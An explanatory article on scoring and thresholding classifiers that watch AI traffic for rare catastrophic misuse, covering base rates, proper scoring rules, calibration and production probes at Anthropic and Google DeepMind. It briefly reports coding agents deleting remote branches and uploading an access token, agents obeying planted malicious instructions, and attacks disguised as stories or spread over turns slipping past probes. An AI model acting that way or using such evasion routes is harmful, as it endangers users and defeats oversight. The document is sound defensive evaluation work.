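# How to Score and Train Classifiers Meant to Catch Rare Catastrophic AI Behavior

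## Why rare catastrophes defeat ordinary accuracy and loss

AI companies run classifiers on their models' traffic to catch events that are very rare and very dangerous to miss, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. Such classifiers are hard to evaluate, and meteorologists had the same problem in the nineteenth century. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether conditions favored tornadoes in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools three months of his results. A tornado appeared on 28 of the 100 occasions when Finley forecast one, and on 23 of the 2,703 occasions when he did not, so 2,708 of his 2,803 forecasts were correct, or 96.6%.

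Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out a "serious fallacy" in the method. Someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right on 2,752 occasions, or 98.2% of the time. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, considers what would happen if Finley cancelled about half of his tornado warnings by coin flip. He would catch 14 tornadoes instead of 28, but his accuracy would rise to 97.4%.

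### What a safety classifier does

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that runs alongside a main model and judges whether an exchange is harmful. Some look for misuse by users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. They look for harmful output and for requests for certain biology tasks. When one flags an exchange, Opus 5, a less capable model, answers instead. The checks run on every request and also cover the files, search results and stored memory that the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. In other products, a flag leads to a refusal.

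Other classifiers monitor the model itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reads each risky action before it runs. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents of the kind the classifier is meant to stop. One agent deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a human takes over. OpenAI monitors its internal use of GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the monitoring system pages people who can stop the work. The company has since extended similar monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant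 compute cost".

Many of these systems work in stages to save compute. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text. *Exstill* (2026), a processor-design paper that surveys current practice, describes a probe that screens all of Claude's traffic and passes only what it flags to a stronger check that uses more compute.

### The four outcomes and the rates

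Every screened case has one of four outcomes. A harmful case is a hit, or true positive, if the classifier flags it, and a miss, or false negative, if it doesn't. A harmless case is a false alarm, or false positive, if the classifier flags it, and a correct negative if it doesn't. Finley's counts were 28 hits, 23 misses, 72 false alarms and 2,680 correct negatives.

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. Finley's was 28 out of 51, or 55%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, which for Finley was 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, which for him was 28 out of 100. The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. Both depend on the same 72 false alarms, which are 2.6% of the harmless cases and 72% of the flagged cases. Stephenson notes that forecasters call the first figure the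 false alarm rate and the second the false alarm ratio.

The base rate, written π, is the share of all screened cases that are truly harmful. For Finley's tornadoes it was 51 out of 2,803, or 1.8%. For an AI company, π depends heavily on what the company counts as harmful. Anthropic deliberately blocks Fable 5 from much professional virology because weapons work and vaccine work can look alike, so the classifier's own rules don't count stopping an honest virologist as an error. If only real weapons work counted as harmful, π would be far smaller.

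Precision depends on π, but recall and the false positive rate do not, as long as the mix of cases within each group stays the same. Anthropic tested the auto-mode classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and found a false positive rate of 0.4%. On 52 real dangerous actions, it missed 17%, so recall was 83%. The second set is small because each example requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. If we take both rates at face value, 68% of the classifier's flags are right when one action in 100 is dangerous, but only 2% are right when one in 10,000 is.

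### Ten harmful exchanges in ten million

Suppose a company screens 10 million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful, so π is one in a million. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Both rates are excellent, and much better than Finley's. On average, the classifier catches 9.5 of the 10 harmful exchanges and falsely flags about 10,000 of the other 9,999,990.

| | Finley, 1884 | 10 million exchanges |
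|---|---|---|
| Hits | 28 | 9.5 |
| Misses | 23 | 0.5 |
| False alarms | 72 | about 10,000 |
| Correct negatives | 2,680 | about 9,990,000 |
| Base rate | 1.8% | 0.0001% |
| Recall | 55% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 28% | 0.095% |
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy of never flagging | 98.2% | 99.9999% |

For each real catch there are about 1,050 false alarms. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out how selective a flag has to be to do better. The argument concerns tools that predict violent crime by defendants awaiting trial, but the formula is general. Divide recall by the false positive rate to get the likelihood ratio, LR, which says how many times likelier the classifier is to flag a harmful case than a harmless one. Then

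precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1/LR)).

For at least half of the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio (LR) must be at least (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate. That is 99 at a base rate of 1% and 999,999 at a base rate of one in a million. The classifier in the example has an LR of 950, so to reach 999,999 with recall still at 95%, the company would have to cut the false positive rate from one in a thousand to about one in a million. Rescaling the scores does not help, because Pollanen proves that a transformation that keeps cases in the same order does not change the LR at each threshold.

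A precision of 0.095% is not necessarily bad. Compared with having no classifier, the company gets 9.5 catches and 10,000 false alarms, which is worthwhile if one miss is more than about 1,050 times as bad as one false alarm. That may well be true for a biological weapon, particularly if a false alarm only means that a weaker model answers. Low precision is more worrying when a person has to review each flag. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's actions, and researchers swapped in one clearly dangerous command partway through each session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. They had no code of their own at risk, so people protecting real work may do better,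 but a similar decline is a concern for a reviewer who has to read a thousand harmless cases for every harmful one.

Accuracy registers none of this. It is the sum of two parts:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − false positive rate).

With π at one in a million, raising recall from zero to 100% adds only one millionth to accuracy. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) states that as π goes to zero, accuracy converges to the share of harmless cases not flagged, so recall no longer affects it. The F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, also fails because precision shrinks along with π. The classifier in the example gets an F1 of about 0.002 out of a possible 1.

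Accuracy also counts a miss and a false alarm as one error each, which would be a fault even if harmful cases were common. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that ranking classifiers by accuracy amounts to ranking them by expected harm under the assumption that the two errors are equally harmful. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two conferences that were not about health, accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers, used in more than half of the cases.

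The philosopher C. S. Peirce had proposed a fix by November 1884. He subtracted the false positive rate from recall, which gives Finley 0.523 and someone who never forecasts a tornado zero. This resolves Gilbert's objection, but the ten-million-exchange classifier still gets a high score, 0.949, despite its 10,000 false alarms. In the same paper, Peirce gave an expression for the average profit per forecast, which Murphy considered quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of what a weather forecast is worth.

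### Why the average loss hardly moves

Most classifiers produce a probability of harm, p, and the flag comes afterwards, when someone compares p with a threshold. So it might seem better to score the probabilities directly. Two formulas are standard:

- Log loss: −ln p if the case is harmful, −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless.
- Brier score: (1 − p)² if the case is harmful, p² if it is harmless.

Lower is better for both log loss and the Brier score. If a classifier gives a case a 0.2 probability of being harmful, its log loss is 1.61 if the case turns out harmful and 0.22 if it does not. Its Brier score is 0.64 if the case is harmful and 0.04 if it is not. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating the true probability. They therefore reward calibration. Among 1,000 cases that a calibrated classifier puts at 2%, about 20 turn out harmful.

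Now take a "classifier" that ignores its input and gives every exchange a probability of one in a million. It is perfectly calibrated, and it can't tell a bomb-maker from a baker. Its average log loss is

−0.000001 × ln(0.000001) − 0.999999 × ln(0.999999) ≈ 0.0000138 + 0.0000010 = 0.0000148.

A perfect detector has a loss of zero, so its log loss is 0.0000148 lower than that of a detector with no information about individual cases. The gap in Brier score is 0.000001. If half of all exchanges were harmful, the gap in log loss would be 0.693, about 47,000 times as large.

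Tiny errors on every harmless exchange, or large errors on a few, can cancel a gap of that size. A detector that gives all 10 harmful exchanges a probability of 1 and each harmless one a probability of 15 in a million has an average loss no better than that of the constant forecast, although it separates the two groups perfectly and would make no mistakes at any sensible threshold. The whole gain also disappears if the detector is perfect except on 33 harmless exchanges out of the 10 million, to which it gives a probability of 0.99.

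Comparing a classifier's log loss with that of a constant forecast makes the result easier to interpret, but no more stable. Suppose the classifier from the example states calibrated probabilities, about 0.00095 for a flagged exchange and 0.00000005 for an unflagged one. Its average log loss is about 0.0000085, which is 43% below the constant forecast's. That difference is easy to notice, but it rests on very few cases. Over 10 million exchanges, the classifier's losses add up to about 84.5, and a single unflagged harmless exchange that an annotator marks as harmful by mistake would add 16.8 to that sum.

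Log loss also ignores the difference in stakes. If the classifier gives a harmful exchange a 0.01 probability of being harmful, the penalty is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. If it gives a harmless exchange a probability of 0.99, the penalty is −ln(1 − 0.99), which is the same. The Brier score is also equal for the two errors, at 0.98. Yet the first error may let someone get instructions for growing a pathogen, while the second may send a student's homework question to a weaker model. Airport fog forecasts have the same problem. Missing fog is so expensive that deliberately forecasting too much of it can be justified, but squared-error scores penalize this heavily, as the Australian weather researchers at CAWCR note in their guide to checking forecasts.

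People disagree about whether the symmetry is a defect, since a probability is supposed to describe the world, and weighing the stakes is the job of whoever acts on it. There are four main approaches. The first is to leave the loss alone, train for accurate probabilities, and account for the full harm of a miss when setting the threshold, so that the company flags even quite improbable harm. The second is to build that harm into the scoring rule, which then gives the most weight to errors that would change a high-stakes decision. The third, often used by engineers who can handle only so many false alarms, is to fix that number in advance and choose whichever classifier catches the most within it. The fourth is to measure how long the classifier holds out against skilled people trying to get past it, instead of averaging its performance over ordinary traffic.

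## Train for accurate probabilities and put the cost in the threshold

A symmetric loss such as log loss needs no change if whoever acts on the probabilities takes the stakes into account. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends training the classifier on the data as they are, then using its probabilities to work out which action has the lower expected cost. That action can differ from the one that suits the more likely outcome. In Elkan's example, a bank may be right to refuse a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

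### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs K, and correct decisions cost nothing. If an exchange has probability p of being harmful, flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p, since that is the chance of a false alarm. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × K. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p × K > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1/(1 + K).

The right-hand side is the cost threshold, c. If a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm, c is 0.0001, and the system should flag even an exchange that is 99.98% likely to be harmless.

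Correct decisions can have costs too, such as the hour a reviewer might spend on a hit. K is then the extra cost of a miss over a hit, divided by the extra cost of a false alarm over a correct negative. Elkan shows that the four costs always reduce to this one number, provided that each error is worse than the correct decision. Flores and colleagues prove that c is the best threshold for any calibrated model. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) call this rule "score-driven" and trace it back to Murphy.

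The main advantage of this approach is that K plays no part in training. If a company decides that a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 9,999 times, it moves the cutoff from 0.0001 to 0.001 and leaves the classifier alone. Two products can also share a classifier but use different cutoffs, for example if a flag brings in a weaker model in one and ends the conversation in the other. Leaving K out of training loses nothing in principle, because if the probabilities were exactly right given everything the classifier can observe, no other classifier with the same inputs could do better at any K.

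The cutoff can vary from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If the bank approves a payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it otherwise. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $10,000 payment once it passes about 2%. An AI company could likewise set a lower cutoff for questions about smallpox than for questions about ricin. K is hard to choose, but people who disagree about it can still agree on whether the probabilities are accurate.

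### Scores from balanced training data

Developers often train on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples because ordinary traffic contains almost no harmful ones. The classifier's scores are then far too high for ordinary traffic, but anyone who knows the base rate can correct them.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an exchange is harmful are the odds before anyone looks at it, π/(1 − π), times a likelihood ratio. Here the ratio says how many times likelier such an exchange is among harmful cases than among harmless ones. In a balanced training set the prior odds are 1, so the classifier's odds are simply the likelihood ratio. In traffic with a base rate of one in a million, the prior odds are 1 to 999,999. On the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), the correction means adding

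ln(0.000001/0.999999) ≈ −13.8.

If harmful cases make up a share b of the training data instead of half, the amount to add is ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(b/(1 − b)).

| Raw score | Raw log-odds | Corrected log-odds | True probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −9.2 | −23.0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.5 | 0 | −13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | −9.2 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | −4.6 | about 1 in 100 |

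For K = 9,999, the right cutoff on the raw score is therefore 0.99 rather than 0.0001. A company that forgot the correction and used 0.0001 as the raw-score cutoff would act on chances of harm as low as one in ten billion, and would probably flag most of its traffic.

The correction assumes that the training data and the traffic differ only in their base rates. Within the harmful cases, and within the harmless ones, each kind of example has to be as common in training as in use. Deleting harmless examples at random preserves these proportions, but adding invented harmful examples changes them. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the correction fails after SMOTE, a popular method that makes artificial examples by interpolating between real ones. Attacks written by hired testers may also break the assumption if real attackers write differently.

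Some developers rebalance the training data to build K into the classifier. By Elkan's formula, a developer who wants a cutoff of 0.5 to have the same effect as a cutoff of 0.0001 would keep only one in 9,999 harmless examples. Elkan expected rebalancing to bring little benefit with the standard methods of the time, and recent medical evidence is consistent with that. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained risk models on ten clinical datasets, covering 605,842 patients, after balancing the training data in three ways. None of the three improved the AUROC, which is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The AUROC fell by at most 0.01, and the Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080. They note that moving the threshold alone can often produce the same gain in recall as rebalancing.

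Balancing the training data may not help probes either when harmful examples are very scarce. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) found that, on spam and honesty tasks, training with many negative examples made better use of the few positive ones, on average, than training on balanced data.

### When the less accurate classifier is better

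Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful and a company must choose between two classifiers. Classifier A has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. Classifier B has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.01%.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 99 | 80 |
| Misses | 1 | 20 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.988% |
| Precision | 1% | 44% |
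| Total cost if K = 100 | 10,099 | 2,100 |
| Total cost if K = 9,999 | 19,998 | 200,080 |

B is far more accurate than A, with 120 errors to A's 10,000. But A catches 19 more harmful exchanges and raises 9,899 more false alarms, so it is the better choice whenever K is more than 9,899/19, or about 521. At K = 9,999, B's total cost is ten times A's.

A and B could well be the same classifier with two different cutoffs. If so, B's 19 extra misses come from its higher cutoff, not from the loss function, and lowering the cutoff would fix them without retraining.

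The break-even point depends on the base rate. If only one exchange in the million were harmful, A would still produce about 9,900 more false alarms than B but catch only 0.19 more harmful exchanges on average. A would then be better only if K exceeded about 52,000.

### Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that follows this approach closely. The researchers trained probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. They used log loss (cross-entropy) with no extra weight on misses. Attacks made up 62% of the 3,175 training examples they list.

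The stakes came in afterwards. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points. Then, on separate validation data, they chose the threshold and the training run with the lowest weighted average of error rates. The weights were:

- 50 for the false positive rate on ordinary prompts
- 5 for the miss rate on attacks
- 2 for the false positive rate on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

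This looks upside down. Helping with a cyberattack is surely worse than holding up a harmless coding question, yet the false positive rate on ordinary prompts gets ten times the weight of the miss rate. The reason it can make sense is that these are weights on rates, whereas K is a weight on cases. The average cost per exchange is

π × K × miss rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate.

With π at one in a million and K at 10,000, the miss rate is multiplied by 0.01 and the false positive rate by almost exactly 1. So the false positive rate should get about 100 times the weight of the miss rate, even though each miss is 10,000 times as bad as each false alarm. If ten of ten million exchanges are harmful, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds 100,000 false alarms, while raising the miss rate by one point adds an average of 0.1 misses, which is as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

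Hernández-Orallo and colleagues combine the base rate and the costs into the skew, the share of the total weight that belongs to the miss rate. Here the skew is about 1%. Someone who confuses a paper's weights on error rates with costs per case, in either direction, will be off by a factor of about a million at this base rate.

Kramár and colleagues say they chose their weights because attacks are rare (they write "true negatives", evidently meaning positives) and because they want almost never to flag ordinary prompts. They give no cost ratio, but the weights imply one for any base rate. Their list of datasets marks only ordinary short prompts and short attacks for validation, so the choice of threshold depended on the ratio of 50 to 5. That ratio is right if K is about 100,000 and one prompt in a million is an attack, or if K is about 1,000 and the base rate is one in 10,000. The low weight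 on hard negatives is consistent with the same reasoning, since security questions are presumably a small part of Gemini's traffic.

In an earlier version, the miss rate had a weight of 1. That produced fewer false positives, but so many misses that they raised the weight to 5. The effect on the probe design they eventually selected was large:

| Error rate on test data | Miss weight 1 | Miss weight 5 |
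|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

Both columns used the same training loss. Revising the assumed stakes required only setting a new threshold and choosing again among the training runs.

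The selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job. Its weighted test error was 2.64%, against 2.04% for Flash. Because the probe gives a graded score, the system can use two thresholds, letting low-scoring prompts through, flagging high-scoring ones, and sending the rest to Flash. This combination had a lower error than either alone while sending fewer than 10% of prompts to Flash, although the error bars are wide. Google has since put misuse probes informed by this work into its public Gemini products. The miss rate on disguised attacks is still very high. A 0.7% false positive rate is also very high if every flag has consequences, since it means 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts.

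### Calibration in the extreme tail

The weak point of this approach is that the threshold c lies where probabilities are hardest to get right. With c at 0.0001, exchanges that score 0.0001 must be harmful about once in 10,000 times. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of calibration, is too coarse to establish this. It groups cases by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. The best-calibrated model had an average ECE of 0.0875, so its probabilities were off by almost nine percentage points, hundreds of times the threshold. Two of the strongest classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable probabilities. Much of the error may come from cases far from the threshold, but an average can't show whether it does.

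Even mild overconfidence matters when harm is this rare. Suppose a probe is trained on balanced data, and the true log-odds for such data are only 0.7 times what it reports. A raw score of 0.99 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 25 instead of 99. At a base rate of one in a million, the probability of harm is 0.000025 instead of 0.0001, so for K = 9,999 the cutoff on the raw score should be 0.9986 instead of 0.99.

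A classifier can rank cases well and still do badly under the threshold rule. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare a naive Bayes model with a decision tree. Naive Bayes has the better AUROC, 0.79 against 0.67, but less accurate probabilities. When the threshold equals c, the average loss over all cost ratios (for this rule, the Brier score) is 0.328 for naive Bayes and 0.231 for the tree. When they instead set the threshold by rank, flagging a larger share of cases the worse a miss is, naive Bayes has the lower loss, 0.188 against 0.248.

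The standard reply is that recalibration can fix poor calibration without changing the loss. It uses held-out cases with known outcomes to map each raw score to a probability. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never decreases. In Liu's experiments on five datasets, models trained after SMOTE had an average ECE of 0.061. Platt scaling cut it to 0.021 and isotonic regression to 0.025, both better than the 0.052 of models trained on the original data, and the ranking barely changed for the worse. But Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration did not fully undo the distortion from rebalancing.

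Developers can also skip the probabilities and choose the cutoff with the lowest cost on held-out data, as Google DeepMind in effect did. Flores and colleagues say this amounts to recalibrating. The probe then only has to rank prompts well, but the held-out data have to resemble the traffic. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, used much the same method at the AI company Reflection AI. They trained a probe using log loss with equal weight on harmful and harmless passages, then chose a threshold on validation data. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test set and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. On a separate collection of ordinary coding sessions, it flagged 0.56%.

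Such shifts can also make results worse. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will carry out malicious instructions planted in the data it reads. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to obey the instructions.

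Recalibrating on fresh data from actual traffic would help with this, where such data exist. *ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that isotonic regression and similar methods improve calibration on average but guarantee nothing about the false positive rate at a particular threshold. The rarest outcome in Liu's datasets occurred in 1.4% of cases, which is far more often than one in a million. In a range of scores where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a company would have to label about 100,000 exchanges to find ten harmful ones. If it has no harmful examples from that range, Platt scaling can only extend a curve fitted to other scores. Isotonic regression assigns a probability of zero to every exchange that scores below the lowest-scoring harmful example, so the system would never flag those exchanges, however large K is.

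## Put the cost into the scoring rule

Suppose two classifiers output imperfect probabilities, and a company wants to know which is more reliable around its cost threshold. Log loss and the Brier score are poor guides because both average over all thresholds, including many the company would never use. Some statisticians therefore keep the probabilities but change how much each threshold counts in the average.

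### Every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum over thresholds

A simple loss uses a single cost threshold, c. A company that uses this threshold flags an exchange if the stated probability, q, is above c. The penalty is c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. Because c equals 1/(1 + K), the penalty for a miss is K times the penalty for a false alarm. For a given outcome, the penalty depends only on which side of c the forecast falls. With c at 0.0001, a harmful exchange incurs the same penalty of 0.9999 whether its stated probability was 0.00005 or zero.

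Now add up the simple losses for all values of c, giving each one a threshold weight w(c). If the exchange is harmful, a forecast of q produces a miss at every threshold above q. If it is harmless, the forecast produces a false alarm at every threshold below q. The total penalties are:

- Harmful: ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, from c = q to c = 1.
- Harmless: ∫ c w(c) dc, from c = 0 to c = q.

Any weights that are never negative give a proper scoring rule, since the true probability is a best forecast at each threshold separately. Conversely, apart from technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a sum of this kind. Shuford, Albert and Massengill published a version of this result for smooth rules in 1966, Savage another in 1971, and Schervish the most general one in 1989. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen,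 2005) gives a short proof and uses the result to design new losses. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) extends the same idea to several other statistical measures and recommends describing each by its weights, because two measures with the same weights are identical.

Anyone who picks a proper scoring rule also picks a set of weights on cost ratios, perhaps without noticing. *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) interprets the weights as a population of users. In its example, a storm forecast serves fishermen, who may drown if they ignore a real storm, and restaurant owners, who lose money if they send staff home for a storm that never comes. A fisherman might act on a 25% chance of a storm, and a restaurant owner only on a 75% chance. A symmetric rule gives the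 two groups equal weight, which may be wrong when safety is at stake.

### The weights behind the Brier score and log loss

Giving every threshold the same weight, w(c) = 1, produces half the Brier score:

- Harmful: ∫ (1 − c) dc from q to 1 = (1 − q)²/2.
- Harmless: ∫ c dc from 0 to q = q²/2.

Papers differ on whether to include the factor of two. Flores and colleagues omit it from their theorem, although it appears in their proof, while others double the simple loss so that the total is the full Brier score. The ranking of classifiers is the same either way.

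For log loss, the weight is 1/(c(1 − c)), which cancels one factor in each integral:

- Harmful: ∫ (1/c) dc from q to 1 = −ln q.
- Harmless: ∫ 1/(1 − c) dc from 0 to q = −ln(1 − q).

This weight is uniform on the log-odds scale, because if ℓ = ln(c/(1 − c)), then dℓ = dc/(c(1 − c)).

Suppose a company thinks a miss is between about 1,000 and 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Its cost threshold is then between 0.00001 and 0.001. The Brier score gives that range about 0.1% of its weight. It gives half of its weight to thresholds above 0.5, which only make sense if a false alarm is worse than a miss.

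Log loss is much better in this respect because each tenfold step in c gets about the same weight when c is small. Its total weight is infinite, so the range's share can't be given as a percentage. For the constant forecast of one in a million in the ten-million-exchange example, about 31% of the log loss comes from thresholds between 0.00001 and 0.001. Another 47% comes from thresholds above 0.001, which the company would never use.

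### Beta weights

Buja and colleagues suggest a family of weights with two adjustable numbers, α and β:

w(c) = c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1).

Setting α and β both to 0 gives log loss, and setting both to 1 gives half the Brier score. Setting α/(α + β) equal to a particular cost threshold centers the weight there. As α + β grows, the weight concentrates around that threshold, until the rule is practically the simple loss at a single c.

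For a threshold of 0.0001, one choice is α = 1 and β = 9,999, which puts about 90% of the weight between 0.00001 and 0.001. If we scale the weights to add up to 1, the penalty is 0.9999 for giving a harmful exchange a probability of 0 and 0.0001 for giving a harmless one a probability of 1, so the ratio is 9,999, the intended K.

Some asymmetric rules are less extreme. Elliott and colleagues describe one with weight 1/c, for users who particularly fear misses. Its penalty is −ln q + q − 1 for a harmful case and q for a harmless one. Giving a harmful exchange a probability of 0.01 incurs a penalty of 3.6, less than four times the penalty for giving a harmless one a probability of 0.99.

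A tightly focused rule barely distinguishes between forecasts outside its focus. With α = 1 and β = 9,999, the penalty on a harmful exchange is 0.37 at a stated probability of 0.0001, but only 0.00005 at 0.001 and practically zero at 0.01 or 0.9. Merkle and Steyvers call such a rule "practically non-strict" in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*.

They also tested whether the choice of rule matters with real forecasters, using ten volunteers who had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events. The volunteers' rankings by the Brier score and by log loss had a rank correlation of only 0.15. One forecaster came third by the Brier score but last by log loss, because of some extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. Another came sixth by the Brier score but first by a beta rule with α = 9 and β = 3, which emphasizes high probabilities. The sample is small, but the result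 contradicts a common belief that all strictly proper rules produce much the same ranking.

Flores and colleagues object that α + β is hard to choose. A doctor or a safety team may be able to say which cost ratios are plausible, but few people have a view on how spread out a beta distribution should be.

### Winkler's rule

Winkler (1994) also objected that the usual symmetric rules give a perfectly calibrated forecaster the worst expected score on cases with a probability of one half. Someone who forecasts rain in a desert will therefore tend to outscore an equally skilled colleague in a city where it rains on half of all days. For the same reason, a constant forecast of one in a million has an excellent Brier score when the event is rare. A common remedy is to report how much a forecaster improves on a baseline, but Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules,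 Prediction, and Estimation* that such "skill scores" are generally improper.

In *Evaluating Probabilities*, Winkler developed a family of asymmetric rules that measure skill and remain proper, and applied a quadratic one to rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service. The quadratic rule has a reference probability r, usually the base rate. Higher scores are better:

- Harmful: ((1 − r)² − (1 − q)²)/T.
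- Harmless: (r² − q²)/T.

Here T is (1 − r)² if q is at least r, and r² if q is lower. A forecast of r scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1, whatever the base rate.

This solves Winkler's problem but not the cost problem. The formula implies a threshold weight of 2/r² below r and 2/(1 − r)² above it. If r is one in a million, 99.9999% of the weight falls on thresholds below r. Those thresholds are right only if a miss is more than about a million times as bad as a false alarm.

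The classifier from the ten-million-exchange example, with 95% recall and 10,000 false alarms, scores about 0.90 if its probabilities are calibrated. With the same recall and 100,000 false alarms, it would still score 0.89. Yet at K = 9,999, a company that acted on all of those flags would be worse off than one with no classifier. Moving r from the base rate to the cost threshold would fix this, but the constant forecast would then no longer score zero.

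### Bounded scores

The simplest way to leave out irrelevant thresholds is to give them no weight. Flores and colleagues choose a lowest plausible threshold, a, and a highest, b, and count only the thresholds between them. For log loss, the weight on a threshold c is still 1/(c(1 − c)) inside that range but zero outside it.

If an exchange is harmful and q lies between a and b, the integral of 1/c now runs from q to b, so the penalty is ln b − ln q. If q is below a, the forecast is a miss at every threshold in the range, and the penalty is ln b − ln a. If q is above b, there is no penalty. All three cases follow from one formula if we first "clip" q, replacing anything below a with a and anything above b with b:

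- Harmful: −ln(clipped q) + ln b.
- Harmless: −ln(1 − clipped q) + ln(1 − a).

This is ordinary log loss on the clipped probability, plus a constant that depends on the type of case but not on the forecast. Dividing by the width of the range in log-odds turns the sum into an average. The same argument for the Brier score gives ((1 − clipped q)² − (1 − b)²)/2 for a harmful case and ((clipped q)² − a²)/2 for a harmless one. Flores and colleagues print the log formula with its sign reversed and the Brier formula with a factor of two missing.

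The table shows the penalties for a few forecasts when a is 0.00001 and b is 0.001.

| Stated probability | Log loss if harmful | Bounded log loss if harmful | Log loss if harmless | Bounded log loss if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.00099 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00099 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 4.6 | 0.00099 |

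A harmful exchange given a probability of 0.01 no longer incurs a penalty, because a company with a threshold in this range would have flagged it. A harmless exchange given 0.99 now incurs the same penalty as one given 0.001, since each counts as one false alarm. The penalty for the worst miss is about 4,650 times the penalty for the worst false alarm.

The bounds can reverse a ranking. Take classifiers A and B from the earlier comparison, in which A caught 99 of 100 harmful exchanges with 9,999 false alarms and B caught 80 with 100. Suppose each classifier states just two probabilities, one for flagged exchanges and one for the rest, and both are calibrated. Their total penalties are:

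| Total over a million exchanges | Constant forecast | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 100.0 | 99.0 | 64.4 |
| Log loss | 1,021 | 571 | 360 |
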